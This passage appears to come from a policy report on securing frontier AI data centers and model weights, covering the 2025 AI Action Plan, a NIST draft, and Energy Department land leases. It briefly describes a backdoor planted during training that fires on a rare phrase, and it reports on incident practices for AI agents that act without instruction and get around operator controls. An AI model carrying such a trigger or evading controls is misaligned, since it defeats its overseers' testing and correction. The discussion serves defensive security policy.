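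The benefits resemble those IFP wanted to trade for security. The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), lists loans, grants and tax incentives. The order also calls for new categorical exclusions, speeds up permits and offers federal land. It presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to trigger NEPA review, so a company could take a large federal loan and still avoid the delay that federal money used to bring.

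None of the security language in the new order requires companies to protect their models. The national security test is only one way to qualify, and a large project can qualify without it. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* interprets the test as a way for smaller projects to qualify, since the administration's AI Action Plan treats American leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Section 3 directs agencies to identify existing financial support "consistent with the protection of national security". Section 9 lets the Defense Department lease land on military installations "subject to security and force protection considerations". This wording could justify a security term in a lease but does not require one, and it seems to be at least as much about protecting the base from the data center as about protecting the data center itself.

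The administration met two of IFP's criticisms, at least in part, by making permits easier to get and dropping the clean power requirement. But it moved away from IFP's position on security by offering companies help without security conditions. A company with a 500-megawatt project on private land can now ask for faster permits without promising anything about its model weights, so it has no reason to accept SL4 in exchange for them.

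Agencies still have some room to bargain for security, because the order does not entitle any particular company to a loan or a lease. The Commerce Department could write security terms into a loan agreement, and an agency that owns land could write them into a lease. In October 2025, for example, the Air Force invited companies to lease land on its bases for data centers that they would finance, own and operate. The Department of the Air Force's *AI Data Centers FAQ* lists cash or in-kind payment as the return for the land. Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power* reports that the Energy Department was also seeking tenants for four sites that autumn. That department could also decide how much security to ask for.

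## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the standards work that followed

On July 23, 2025, the day President Trump revoked Biden's order, his administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, a 28-page strategy. One short provision calls for data centers that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. The provision covers data centers where soldiers and intelligence officers would use AI, but not those where companies train it. A year later, NIST published a draft that cites the plan but covers all kinds of AI data centers.

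### What the plan recommends

The provision appears under the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". The reasoning is brief. AI is already well suited to processing raw intelligence and could become far more capable, so agencies will probably use it with some of the government's most sensitive data. The data centers where agencies use these models must therefore resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Two recommendations follow:

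- The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), should lead the creation of new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. They should work with industry and, where appropriate, with federally funded research and development centers. These are research institutions that outside organizations run for the government, and RAND runs several of them.
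- Agencies should make more use of classified computing environments that can handle AI work securely and at scale.

The provision sets no deadline or budget, and it names four leaders without giving any of them the final decision.

The provision describes the attacker in terms close to RAND's definition of SL5 but doesn't mention RAND's levels. "Resistant" is also a vague goal, and whoever writes the standards will have to decide whether it means that an attack fails or only that it takes longer.

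The provision also refers to data centers where models "are deployed", meaning used after training. This description would fit RAND's secure inference data center well, but not a company's training cluster.

Several other parts of the plan also affect security.

| Subject | Recommendation | What it would help protect |
|---|---|---|
| AI innovations | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies help leading developers guard against hackers, insiders and other threats | Companies' models and research |
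| Data center construction | Build on American products and keep out foreign adversaries' software, hardware and telecommunications equipment | The supply chain |
| Defense Department computing | Sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access in a national emergency | The military's supply of computing power |
| Restricted federal data | Set up secure computing environments at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department | Government data used in research |
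| AI assurance | The Director of National Intelligence publishes a standard for intelligence agencies | The reliability of the AI that agencies use |

The recommendation in the first row is the closest the plan comes to protecting model weights in private hands, but it calls for cooperation and includes no building standard or inspection. Under the emergency agreements, the Defense Department might move sensitive work into commercial data centers during a war, and those centers would not necessarily meet the new standards. The agreements would need security terms that the companies carry out before the emergency.

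The plan also encourages American companies to publish the weights of some models. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the administration thinks such models could become global standards and leaves developers to decide whether to publish. Published weights don't need protection from theft, but if an intelligence agency uses such a model, a secure data center can still protect its questions, documents and answers, and keep anyone from altering its copy of the model.

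Latham & Watkins' *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that the plan does not formally bind agencies or companies. Three executive orders that Trump signed alongside it do bind agencies. One of them, the July permitting order, made the help for builders an instruction to agencies, while the standards for secure data centers remained a recommendation.

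### Government data and developers' weights

A secure data center can protect the government's data and its uses of AI, or it can protect a developer's model weights. The same walls and guards may help with both, but the weights need protection everywhere a copy exists, starting where the developer trains the model.

A company might train a model in an ordinary commercial data center and sell an intelligence agency the right to use it. The agency would carry a copy on encrypted drives into an accredited facility with no internet connection, where analysts would use the model to search intercepted messages. The company would keep the original and continue to sell online access to it.

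A spy who wants the analysts' questions has to get into the classified facility, so the agency's security works as the plan intends. A spy who wants the model can try the company instead. Suppose that in a given year the chance of theft is 20 percent at the company and 1 percent at the agency, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one copy gets out is

1 − (0.80 × 0.99) = 20.8 percent.

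Perfect security at the agency would reduce this only to 20 percent, while halving the risk at the company would reduce it to 10.9 percent. The figures are invented, but whenever the company's copy is much easier to steal than the agency's, money spent on the classified facility does very little to reduce the risk that the weights are stolen.

A saboteur at the company could also alter the model during training, and the agency's couriers would then carry the altered version past the guards. The agency would test the model before using it, but a hidden flaw might appear only in response to a rare phrase that no tester thinks to try. Inspecting the weights might not reveal the flaw either, since the plan acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output.

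So the government can't fully protect its own uses of AI unless the developer's training is also protected to some degree. This seems a stronger reason to extend the standards to private companies than a general appeal to national security, because the government would be protecting something it has bought. But it justifies only part of RAND's program, since protection against tampering would be enough for this purpose even if a foreign state could still copy the weights.

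The two kinds of protection can also overlap inside the classified facility. If the agency trains its copy further on secret reports, the new weights may contain pieces of those reports. Guo and Tomlinson point out that it can be hard to prove that a model has not memorized sensitive information. The agency would have good reason to classify the altered weights, and could probably do so because it produced them. The original weights would still be a trade secret, under completely different rules, even though the two files would be the same size and have nearly the same abilities.

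Each time the company improves its model, the agency must either keep using the old version or bring in the new one, which takes time and gives a saboteur another chance.

It is practical for the government to begin with its own facilities because it already has the authority to set rules for them, officials to inspect them and a budget to pay for them.

Training centers may also need a standard of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation limited its analysis of existing standards to data centers that train frontier models and have one owner and one tenant. Even that narrow case was complex, and the foundation describes the problem as "fractal" once other hardware, ownership arrangements and uses are included. A classified facility that runs models from several companies for several agencies would add most of these complications.

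### NIST's comparison with supercomputers

NIST's computer security staff and CAISI jointly produced the July 2026 draft of Special Publication 800-239. In it, Guo and Tomlinson cite the Action Plan's call for standards, but they drop its limit to military and intelligence use and include training. The draft therefore covers both the company's data center and the agency's in the example above.

Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with high-performance computing systems, the supercomputers that scientists use for large simulations. NIST had already published a threat analysis for supercomputers in 2024, followed by a set of security controls. Both kinds of system have the same four zones. Much of NIST's work should carry over where the systems are alike, so Guo and Tomlinson look for the differences.

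| Zone | Scientific supercomputer | AI data center | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Runs simulations, often with high-precision numbers | Has many more accelerators and uses lower-precision numbers | Accelerators and their software give attackers more to exploit and often lack good monitoring |
| Storage | Relies on fast shared file systems | Adds huge stores of raw text, images and video, and exchanges data with outside systems | Poisoned data can enter, and models can leave |
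| Access | Lets known users log in and transfer data | Also answers requests from customers and other software | An attacker can pose as a customer |
| Management | Configures and monitors the machines | Has to log more users, data and model activity | Unusual behavior is harder to spot |

The difference in precision also affects how long theft would take, though Guo and Tomlinson discuss only its effects on speed, memory and power. A trillion numbers take up 8 terabytes in a 64-bit format used for scientific work and 1 terabyte in an 8-bit format increasingly common in AI. Under any physical limit on the rate of outgoing data, the smaller file would take an eighth as long to steal.

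The comparison saves work, and supercomputers are a sensible starting point because AI data centers borrowed much of their design. It shows where existing controls fall short of an AI data center's needs, but not what would stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND started from what each kind of attacker could do. Guo and Tomlinson mention state-sponsored attackers but do not say how capable an attacker their recommendations should stop. A company could therefore adopt every recommendation in the draft and still not know whether it had met the Action Plan's goal.

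### Theft, tampering and interruption

The draft covers more kinds of harm than RAND's 2024 security levels, which dealt only with theft. Guo and Tomlinson present the threats as one long list, but most of them lead to theft, tampering or interruption.

Some of the newer theft risks come from sharing machines. Cloud companies often run several customers' work on the same server, each in a separate software environment. Malicious code may break out of its environment and reach the server or another customer's data. Even without a breakout, the next customer can find remnants of the last one's data if the operator doesn't clear an accelerator's memory between jobs. A classified facility with a single user would avoid much of this risk but leave some expensive chips idle.

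Tampering can begin before a model reaches the data center. In 2024 the criminal group NullBulge planted malicious code in repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. An attacker already inside can also damage a model while it runs. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same part of a memory chip over and over until nearby bits change. Researchers have shown that these attacks can work on AI accelerators and make a model much less accurate.

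Some of the damage is accidental. Some defective chips pass factory tests and then make arithmetic errors without warning, a problem Guo and Tomlinson call silent data corruption. For a military user, a wrong answer from a defective chip could be as harmful as one from a saboteur, and the operator would also have to work out which had caused it.

Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, is a concern for both theft and tampering. It runs beneath the operating system, so malicious firmware can survive even if the operator wipes the system or replaces the disk. An agency that takes over a used commercial server for classified work therefore can't make it trustworthy just by installing fresh software.

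An attacker can try to interrupt the service by sending questions that require enormous amounts of computation. A disconnected facility is safe from attackers on the internet but still depends on power and cooling. In separate work, NIST is studying the systems that control power and cooling. Protecting the model weights does not prevent interruptions, which would probably matter more to an army in wartime than to most commercial customers.

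Guo and Tomlinson also describe a three-way "trust dilemma" among customers, model owners and data center operators. The intelligence agency example has the same problem. The agency wants to hide its questions from the developer, the developer wants to keep the agency and its contractors from copying the weights, and the operator has to protect its machines from harmful code that either might bring in. A SCIF can keep all outsiders away, but it doesn't protect the three parties inside from one another, so confidential computing would be useful even in a classified building.

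### The remedies in the draft

Guo and Tomlinson offer their remedies as a starting point. The first is to strengthen the gateway that receives customers' requests. The operator would record every question and answer, use AI to screen incoming requests, and look for patterns that suggest someone is trying to imitate the model. This makes sense for a commercial service, but at an intelligence agency the records would reveal what the government wants to know, so the agency would have to guard them as carefully as the original reports.

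The draft also recommends combining zero trust with a hardware root of trust. Under zero trust, the system checks every user, device and program at each request, even if it is already inside the network. A hardware root of trust is a component that attackers can't easily alter, and it checks the software before a machine starts. The draft pairs the hardware root of trust with confidential computing.

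Guo and Tomlinson overstate the protection zero trust offers when they write that it prevents an attacker from stealing the model even after one component fails. An administrator with permission to copy the weights will pass every check, as will an attacker who controls that administrator's account and device. Zero trust can limit how many people have this permission. RAND's draft measures went further for this reason, requiring several people to approve each full copy and physically limiting outgoing data.

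The draft contains a weak version of both. It calls for a person to give final approval to critical actions, such as deploying a new model. It also mentions that some high-security data centers can limit how fast data passes through their gateways, but Guo and Tomlinson give no figure for the limit and do not explain how to choose one. They also mention air gaps only in passing, as something that rules on sensitive data sometimes require.

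Another group of remedies keeps long training runs going when machines fail. In dynamic replay, the working machines repeat only the lost part of the calculation, so the run doesn't have to restart from a checkpoint. This mainly saves time and money, but it could also have a security benefit that Guo and Tomlinson don't discuss. Each checkpoint is another copy of the weights to guard, and an operator who could recover from more failures without checkpoints might be able to save them less often.

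Finally, the draft recommends building security and testing into a data center from the beginning. The advice is sound but hard to apply without more detail, such as how thick the walls should be, which machines need shielding and who may enter. Guo and Tomlinson leave those matters to NIST's related effort.

### What NIST has left for later

The draft covers only the computing environment, so it omits many of the weaknesses that a determined state would try to exploit, such as those in the building, the supply chain and the staff. A company building a facility today would have to look to ICD 705 for physical construction requirements, and to a private draft such as the SL5 Standard, which attempts to combine requirements for all these areas.

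NIST has at least put the missing subjects on its agenda. *Securing AI Data Center*, its page for an online workshop on July 22 and 23, lists facility construction, supply chains, power, and physical and personnel security among the topics. The organizers came from NIST and the Defense Department's high-performance computing program, and so represented two of the four leaders named in the Action Plan. The other two, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council, were not among the organizers, but that is weak evidence about what they are doing, since some of their work on such standards would presumably be classified.

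A separate problem is that NIST has limited authority over national security systems, which most facilities covered by the Action Plan's provision would contain. The draft responds to a call for military and intelligence standards, but under its own statement of authority, its guidance doesn't automatically apply to such systems.

That statement still uses wording from before the June 2026 presidential memorandum, which reversed the default. Even if the memorandum settles the question of authority, a threat analysis with basic recommendations gives an agency little to comply with. The guidelines that are supposed to follow could matter much more.

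### How guidance could become a requirement

The draft is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, argues that government contracts may still come to require the final version. Wiley Rein helps companies comment on NIST's drafts, so it has a commercial interest in treating them as important. But the government already requires contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of controls, through procurement rules and FedRAMP, and some purchases require NIST's guide to supply chain risk.

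A contract could easily cover the data center where an agency uses a model, because the agency is the customer and can refuse to pay if the facility fails an inspection. Covering the facility where the developer trained the model would take an additional clause. The usual rules for contractors protect the government's information, but the model's weights belong to the company.

An agency could justify such a clause by the risk of tampering. The clause might require the developer to record who changed the model during training, check the training data and prove that the delivered copy matches the one tested. These fairly narrow terms would be much easier to negotiate than a demand for SL4 or SL5 throughout the company, which could lead a developer with plenty of other customers to turn the contract down.

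The terms would also have to divide responsibility. Wiley Rein notes that the draft treats security in shared data centers as a joint duty of operators, customers and model owners but puts more weight on the operators. A cloud company can control the doors, firmware and network, but it can't stop a developer from keeping an unprotected copy of its model somewhere else. If the final guidance placed most duties on operators, a developer renting space in a well-secured data center could still be the easiest target.

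### Other guidance since the plan

In December 2025, NIST also released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile (NIST, 2025) and announced a workshop to discuss the profile and new control overlays for AI systems. The overlays adapt SP 800-53, much as the SL5 Standard does. Ferraro explains in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to organizations that adopt AI. A hospital or bank could use it to manage the risks of a model it has bought, but the profile isn't a plan for a data center that could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

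In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover cases in which AI agents act without instruction and get around an operator's controls. Under the practices, developers should shut down the behavior, confirm they have contained it before letting the agents resume work, and notify the government. The practices do not set standards for buildings, but they apply while a company is still making its models, a stage the Action Plan's provision on high-security data centers does not cover.

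Another proposal would involve the government more directly in protecting private facilities. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report recommending that the United States treat AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. The designation would give the industry access to federal services, tools and resources. Unlike the Action Plan's provision, it would cover the developer's original weights as well as the copies in government hands. But companies could presumably decline the help, and those that did would still have no standard to meet.

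## Data centers on Department of Energy land

Since 2025 the Department of Energy has offered land at four of its nuclear sites to companies that would build AI data centers and power plants there. As the landlord, the department can make security compulsory by writing it into the leases. It checks bidders closely for foreign ownership and influence, but mostly lets each bidder draft its own plan for protecting the data center.

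### From 16 sites to four

In April 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy asked companies how they might use 16 of its sites. The department's *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information* page says the sites suit rapid construction because they already have energy infrastructure and could get permits for new power generation quickly. Nuclear News' *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025) cites two other attractions from the request, "secure locations" and the chance to work with the department's laboratories.

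On July 24, 2025, the department chose four sites for AI data centers: Savannah River in South Carolina, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and Idaho National Laboratory. President Trump had revoked President Biden's order the day before, so its lease terms on model weights never applied to any of the four sites.

In the U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the program a step toward "the next Manhattan Project". The reasons he gave were American leadership in AI and energy, a more reliable grid, national security and lower energy costs. He didn't mention keeping models out of foreign hands.

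Each site then ran its own competition. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, ran the one at Savannah River.

| Site | Land on offer | Competition opened | Bids due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 44,000 acres | September 2025 | November 7, 2025 | Selection expected in December 2025; result unclear |
| Oak Ridge | About 245 acres in two areas | September 30, 2025 | December 1, 2025 | Unclear |
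| Savannah River | Ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres, of which NNSA expected to lease up to about 450 | September 30, 2025 | December 2025, apparently extended to January 2026 | Amentum chosen to negotiate in July 2026 |
| Paducah | About 785 acres | October 31, 2025 | January 30, 2026 | Partnership announced in July 2026 |

The Savannah River deadline is uncertain. Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 19 No. 04* gives December 5, but SamSearch's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a listing on a site that tracks government tenders, gives January 9. The later date fits better because NNSA held an information day for bidders on December 9.

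### Tenants and their customers

On July 20, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it would negotiate a lease with Amentum, an engineering contractor that works largely for the government. Amentum would build a 1-gigawatt (GW) data center and about 2 GW of power generation, using natural gas at first and nuclear energy later. The project is very large, but only a fifth of the minimum size that IFP proposed for a cluster in a Special Compute Zone. NNSA stressed that its choice is not a final award and that any lease depends on permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals.

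Amentum doesn't develop frontier models, and the announcement doesn't name a company that would train or run models at the site. The program allows this. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the solicitation for Oak Ridge, lists data center operators, energy companies and consortia among the eligible bidders. At one of the two Oak Ridge areas, a bidder may propose a power plant with no data center.

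AI companies have shown some interest. According to Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, which summarizes the tender documents for Savannah River, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle attended the information day. They may have come as possible bidders, as possible customers of whoever won, or just to listen. (The summaries on Sweetspot need some caution. One of them attributes the whole solicitation to the local electric utility.)

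An AI developer that rents computing power from the tenant has to follow its own contract, not the lease. The department can refuse a sublease at Oak Ridge, but a contract for computing time might not count as one. Bidders have to describe who will use the data center, so the department would know about expected customers. It also screens the bidder and other "Project participants" for foreign influence, but it doesn't make clear whether a customer is a participant. A frontier model could therefore end up on federal land under whatever security terms the two private companies agreed on.

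### What a nuclear site gives a tenant

The most obvious benefit of Department of Energy sites is that they offer a lot of land with a single owner. Tenants take the land as is and pay to clear it, build on it and eventually restore it. Leases at Savannah River can run for up to 50 years, according to Sweetspot.

The sites also have power lines, water and fiber, but less spare power than their history might suggest. Sweetspot's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer* reports that the department advertises 3,000 megawatts (MW) of electrical capacity at Paducah. The site uses about 10 MW, and the department told bidders it could easily upgrade that to 82 MW, with potential for more than 500 MW for a data center. Savannah River has a 20 MW biomass plant, and two 75 MW solar plants are on the way. The three plants could supply at most 170 MW, about a sixth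 of what Amentum's data center would need, so Amentum has to bring its own generation.

Physical protection varies by site. People entering Savannah River need badges and must follow access rules, so a tenant there might get a controlled outer perimeter. Neither of the two areas at Oak Ridge has site-specific security protocols or access restrictions. One of them, Site Area A, is next to Oak Ridge National Laboratory but outside its fence.

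The other, Site Area B, would be a conspicuous place for a secret facility. It includes the footprint of K-25, a Manhattan Project uranium enrichment plant that was once the largest industrial building in the world. The footprint is now part of a national historical park, next to a museum and below a viewing platform. The department presumes that any building on it would have to convey the scale of the old plant to people on the platform, or in its words, "be constructed to draw attention". The organizations that signed a preservation agreement for the site would also have to agree to the building.

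A tenant doesn't automatically get the site's guards either. The Oak Ridge lease covers only land, and the tenant has to negotiate utilities and other services separately. At Paducah, the department offers site services for a fee, and these might include guards. Even where guards are available, a lease doesn't give the tenant an accredited room, clearances for its staff or protection against network attacks.

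### The eight questions at Oak Ridge

Suppose a company wants to train a frontier model on Site Area A, about 95 acres that the department offers for AI data centers only. The solicitation gives these answers to the eight questions for any proposal:

1. Which attacker? The department names none. Every bidder must submit a Security Plan to reduce "potential cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks". A bidder could write that plan with burglars in mind or with a foreign intelligence service in mind, and the two plans would have very little in common.

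2. What building? There is no standard for walls, doors or alarms. Construction must meet the department's security requirements, which the solicitation doesn't spell out, and must not harm the security of the wider site. The tenant pays for a perimeter fence if the government thinks one is necessary. The fence must not keep the department out in an emergency, and the department may also enter at other reasonable times. A tenant following the SL5 Standard would need the lease to specify whether this covers the server hall, because almost everyone who enters a Red Zone needs an escort.

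3. Stray signals? The main terms don't mention them. Distance would help only somewhat. A state highway runs between the two parcels, and the larger one covers 73 acres. If it were a perfect square, its center would be about 270 meters from the nearest edge, and a real server hall would extend closer than that. Whether this is enough without shielding would depend on the equipment and on what listeners can pick up from the road.

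4. What network connections? The department sets no limit and presents high-capacity fiber as one of the area's strengths. It wants data centers that serve "commercial market needs" quickly, and many such customers expect to connect over the internet. A tenant could still build an isolated network for training, but would do so by choice.

5. Who vets the staff? The solicitation requires neither clearances nor a particular background check. The department reviews each project for undue foreign influence and can demand that a particular person leave it. This could remove someone with worrying foreign ties, but it's not a substitute for vetting every technician who can reach the weights.

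6. What about suppliers? Bidders must describe which materials will come from abroad, and the department may favor those that buy American. They must also certify that no project participant is an "Entity of Concern", a category that includes companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List and on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. These rules concern who sells or owns something more than what is inside it. They don't require anyone to inspect the firmware on a chip.

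7. Who decides that it passes? Here the department does. It refines the Security Plan with the chosen bidder, reviews security throughout the lease and can require changes. If it finds a serious risk that the tenant can't reduce enough, it can end the lease.

8. Who is bound, and who pays? The lease binds the tenant, and the project must be viable without government money apart from possible federal loans. Any shielding, guards or specialized hardware would come out of the tenant's budget.

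The seventh answer is the most promising because someone outside the company would have the right to inspect the Oak Ridge building and the power to act, whereas under the SL5 Standard the company's own security chief approves the building. The department expects to base the final Security Plan on "existing standards", but no established standard is specific to AI data centers, so the tenant and the department would have to develop the standard for inspections as they went along.

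The terms put to bidders at Oak Ridge do not require them to build a SCIF, employ cleared staff or protect model weights. A signed lease could be stricter. The Department of Energy attached a draft lease and a list of possible mandatory clauses to the solicitation and reserved the right to add requirements during negotiations.

The other sites are similar, although there is less evidence about them. Sweetspot reports that workers at a tenant's Savannah River facility won't need clearances, and that NNSA has addressed cybersecurity reviews for network connections. At Paducah, bidders must submit security plans, and the department must consent before a tenant transfers its rights to a company under foreign influence. None of these summaries mentions a SCIF or a duty to protect weights, but a summary could easily omit such a clause. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald,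 Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists "secure" computing capacity among the department's aims for the Idaho site.

### What wins a lease

Bidders at Oak Ridge have little reason to offer more security than the department requires. The department judges proposals on five factors. It gives the most weight to what the government gets in return for the land and whether the bidder can pay for the project, followed by the bidder's organization and experience. It gives the least weight to the project description and the project plan. The Security Plan is one of 17 parts of the project plan.

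The Department of Energy reviews foreign influence separately and can reject a bidder with a serious problem, with no right of appeal. Among bidders that pass, one that spends an extra billion dollars on shielding gets almost no credit for it and may look weaker on finances. At Paducah, too, the department separates the national security check from the technical review. The program gives extra encouragement to energy. In Idaho, for example, the department favors projects that include new nuclear power.

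The department could in principle offer tenants cheaper rent in return for meeting SL4. However, its loan office, which can lend up to 80 percent of a project's eligible costs, is subject to a rule against giving the same project a double benefit. A tenant that gets federal land below the market rate may therefore have trouble getting a loan, and could lose more in financing than it saves in rent.

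NIST guidance usually becomes binding through government purchasing. That route is also unavailable here, because the Oak Ridge solicitation is a real estate deal to which the federal purchasing rules don't apply. The department would have to write each security standard into the lease to make it binding.

This could change if a laboratory became a customer. The department's aims for Site Area A include finding projects that could meet Oak Ridge National Laboratory's need for secure computing from as early as October 2028. The laboratory could set conditions in any agreement to buy computing, which would be separate from the lease. Those conditions would naturally cover the laboratory's data first, and protecting the weights of a commercial model at the same site would need another clause.

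### Military bases and the department's own AI

Military bases are the other large source of federal land for data centers. *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* (Bazilian and Owens, 2026) treats bases and energy sites as parts of the same federal effort to open land to developers. The Air Force's October 2025 offer works much like the Energy Department's. A tenant inside the fence of an active base would probably get better physical protection than one at Oak Ridge because the military already controls who comes in, though it does so to protect the base rather than the tenant's models.

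The department treats AI for its own secret work differently. NNSA asked companies and universities for ideas on how its long-term Genesis program could bring advanced AI into nuclear weapons development and nonproliferation, with responses due in January 2026. Sweetspot lists topics including classified AI development, data preparation and ways to work with outside partners. A request for ideas sets no security requirements, but work on weapons data would fall under the existing rules for classified information regardless of who supplied the model. NNSA is planning classified AI for its weapons programs while negotiating a lease for a mainly commercial data center at Savannah River. The difference comes from whose secrets are at stake, even though a developer's weights could be just as attractive to a foreign state.

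### After the land

Bazilian, who directs the Payne Institute for Public Policy at the Colorado School of Mines, and Owens conclude from the early record that control of a site removes one bottleneck, but developers still need to complete leasing, environmental review, power purchasing, grid connection, financing and construction. The program's first year supports their conclusion. In July 2025, Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants* reported that the department might choose developers for all four sites by the end of the year. NNSA chose Amentum almost seven months after that date, and only to begin negotiations.

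Building on federal land adds a step, because the department's decision to sign a lease is subject to environmental review under NEPA. At Oak Ridge, the department can sign a conditional lease before the review is complete, but the tenant generally can't start construction until it is. The law firm Perkins Coie says that the solicitations don't seem to provide for substantial exemptions from permitting, and that grid connections remain one of the largest risks for new power plants.

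The department expects a data center to take six to 18 months to develop and one to two years to build. If Amentum signed a lease at the end of 2026 and kept to that schedule, its data center would open between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This is close to the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, but the security requirements would need to be settled earlier, because tenants complete their designs during the development period, which for Amentum would end between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Adding a requirement for continuous shielding or separate power systems after that would mean redesigning or rebuilding the hall.

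## Do classified-facility rules suit a frontier data center?

The case for requiring SCIF walls and cleared staff at a frontier data center depends on whether they would protect a model well enough to justify the trouble. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that they would. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers the practical problems in more detail. Harris and Harris, both from the company Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators.

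Put together, their case has five premises:

1. Leading states will try to steal the weights of the best models.
2. Ordinary commercial security won't stop them.
3. Security modeled on classified facilities would.
4. The loss of research speed is bearable.
5. Construction has to start years before anyone needs the building.

Aschenbrenner wants models trained and run in data centers with no outside connections and the physical security of a military base. Researchers would hold clearances and work in SCIFs, and the NSA would keep trying to break in to test security. Harris and Harris have similar aims, but as TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* notes, they neither endorse nor oppose a national AI project. They argue that such a project could fail from the start if it were built on today's data centers.

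Both works assume that AI will soon be decisive in military competition. Aschenbrenner thought there was a real possibility that AI would match people at most intellectual work by about 2027. Kannegieter (2024) wrote in *AI Timelines and National Security* that this date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The five premises could still hold if the date were later, but there would be less reason to pay for all of it now.

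### Do states want the weights?

Neither work documents a case in which a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights. Harris and Harris report that lab insiders told them such thefts happened regularly, but they don't name the insiders, the models or the thieves.

The documented cases involve other valuable things. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking AI code in 2022 and 2023 for use in China. According to the indictment, he pasted source files into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC filed lawsuits in 2003 and 2004 alleging that early employees of its Chinese rival SMIC had stolen its secrets. More recently, a Google report found that hackers with various motives had gone after proprietary models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out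 ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China rejects the accusation. If the accusation is true, it is good evidence that someone badly wants these capabilities, but weaker evidence that they will break into a data center, since distillation is an easier way to get part of what they want.

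The first premise is therefore plausible as a forecast, and a cautious defender should probably accept it, but the public record doesn't establish that it has already come true.

### What companies can manage alone

State hackers have breached large technology companies with good security teams. Russian hackers stole email from Microsoft's executives, and Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave them access to sensitive customer data.

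The evidence about AI companies is more anecdotal. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws in the company's systems. One could give a user access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee take weights out undetected. He said the flaws went unaddressed for months, and he didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since. A former defense official judged that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading labs. Readers can't check these anonymous claims, but anonymity isn't a reason to dismiss them, because people with direct knowledge of espionage often can't speak publicly.

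Companies have also improved their security. Wilkins, in Futurism, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had installed fingerprint readers and security airlocks and strengthened its cybersecurity team. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but she stressed that this was her own estimate.

Aschenbrenner gives a good counterexample to his own pessimism. Quantitative trading firms keep their secrets, even though people at these firms told him they could give away their company's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. But these firms usually face competitors, who can't threaten an employee's relatives or call on a national intelligence service.

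The strongest claim in his essay comes from an unnamed security expert, who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its first priority. In the expert's view, getting the chance below 10 percent would require something close to a government project. This is one person's estimate, but it agrees with RAND's view that SL5 would probably need help from the national security community. Companies can plausibly stop criminals and many ordinary state operations by themselves, so the second premise is convincing mainly for the few operations that a leading state cares about most.

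### Would the classified rulebook keep a state out?

Governments have sometimes failed to protect their own secrets. Aschenbrenner's list of successful intelligence operations includes the infiltration of an air-gapped nuclear program and the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. A clearance system can itself become a target because its files show which employees have debts, foreign relatives or something to hide.

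Some insiders have leaked secrets even after passing government vetting for Top Secret clearances. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied a large number of secret files in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, shared classified documents in an online chat group about a decade later.

The two leaks illustrate different risks for an AI company. A few pages or photographs are small enough to get past almost any restriction on data, so taking them resembles stealing a research idea. Copying large numbers of files is closer to stealing weights, which RAND's requirements for several approvals and a physical limit on outgoing data are meant to prevent. Neither requirement comes from ICD 705, so much of the protection for weights would come from rules written for AI, with the SCIF around them as another layer.

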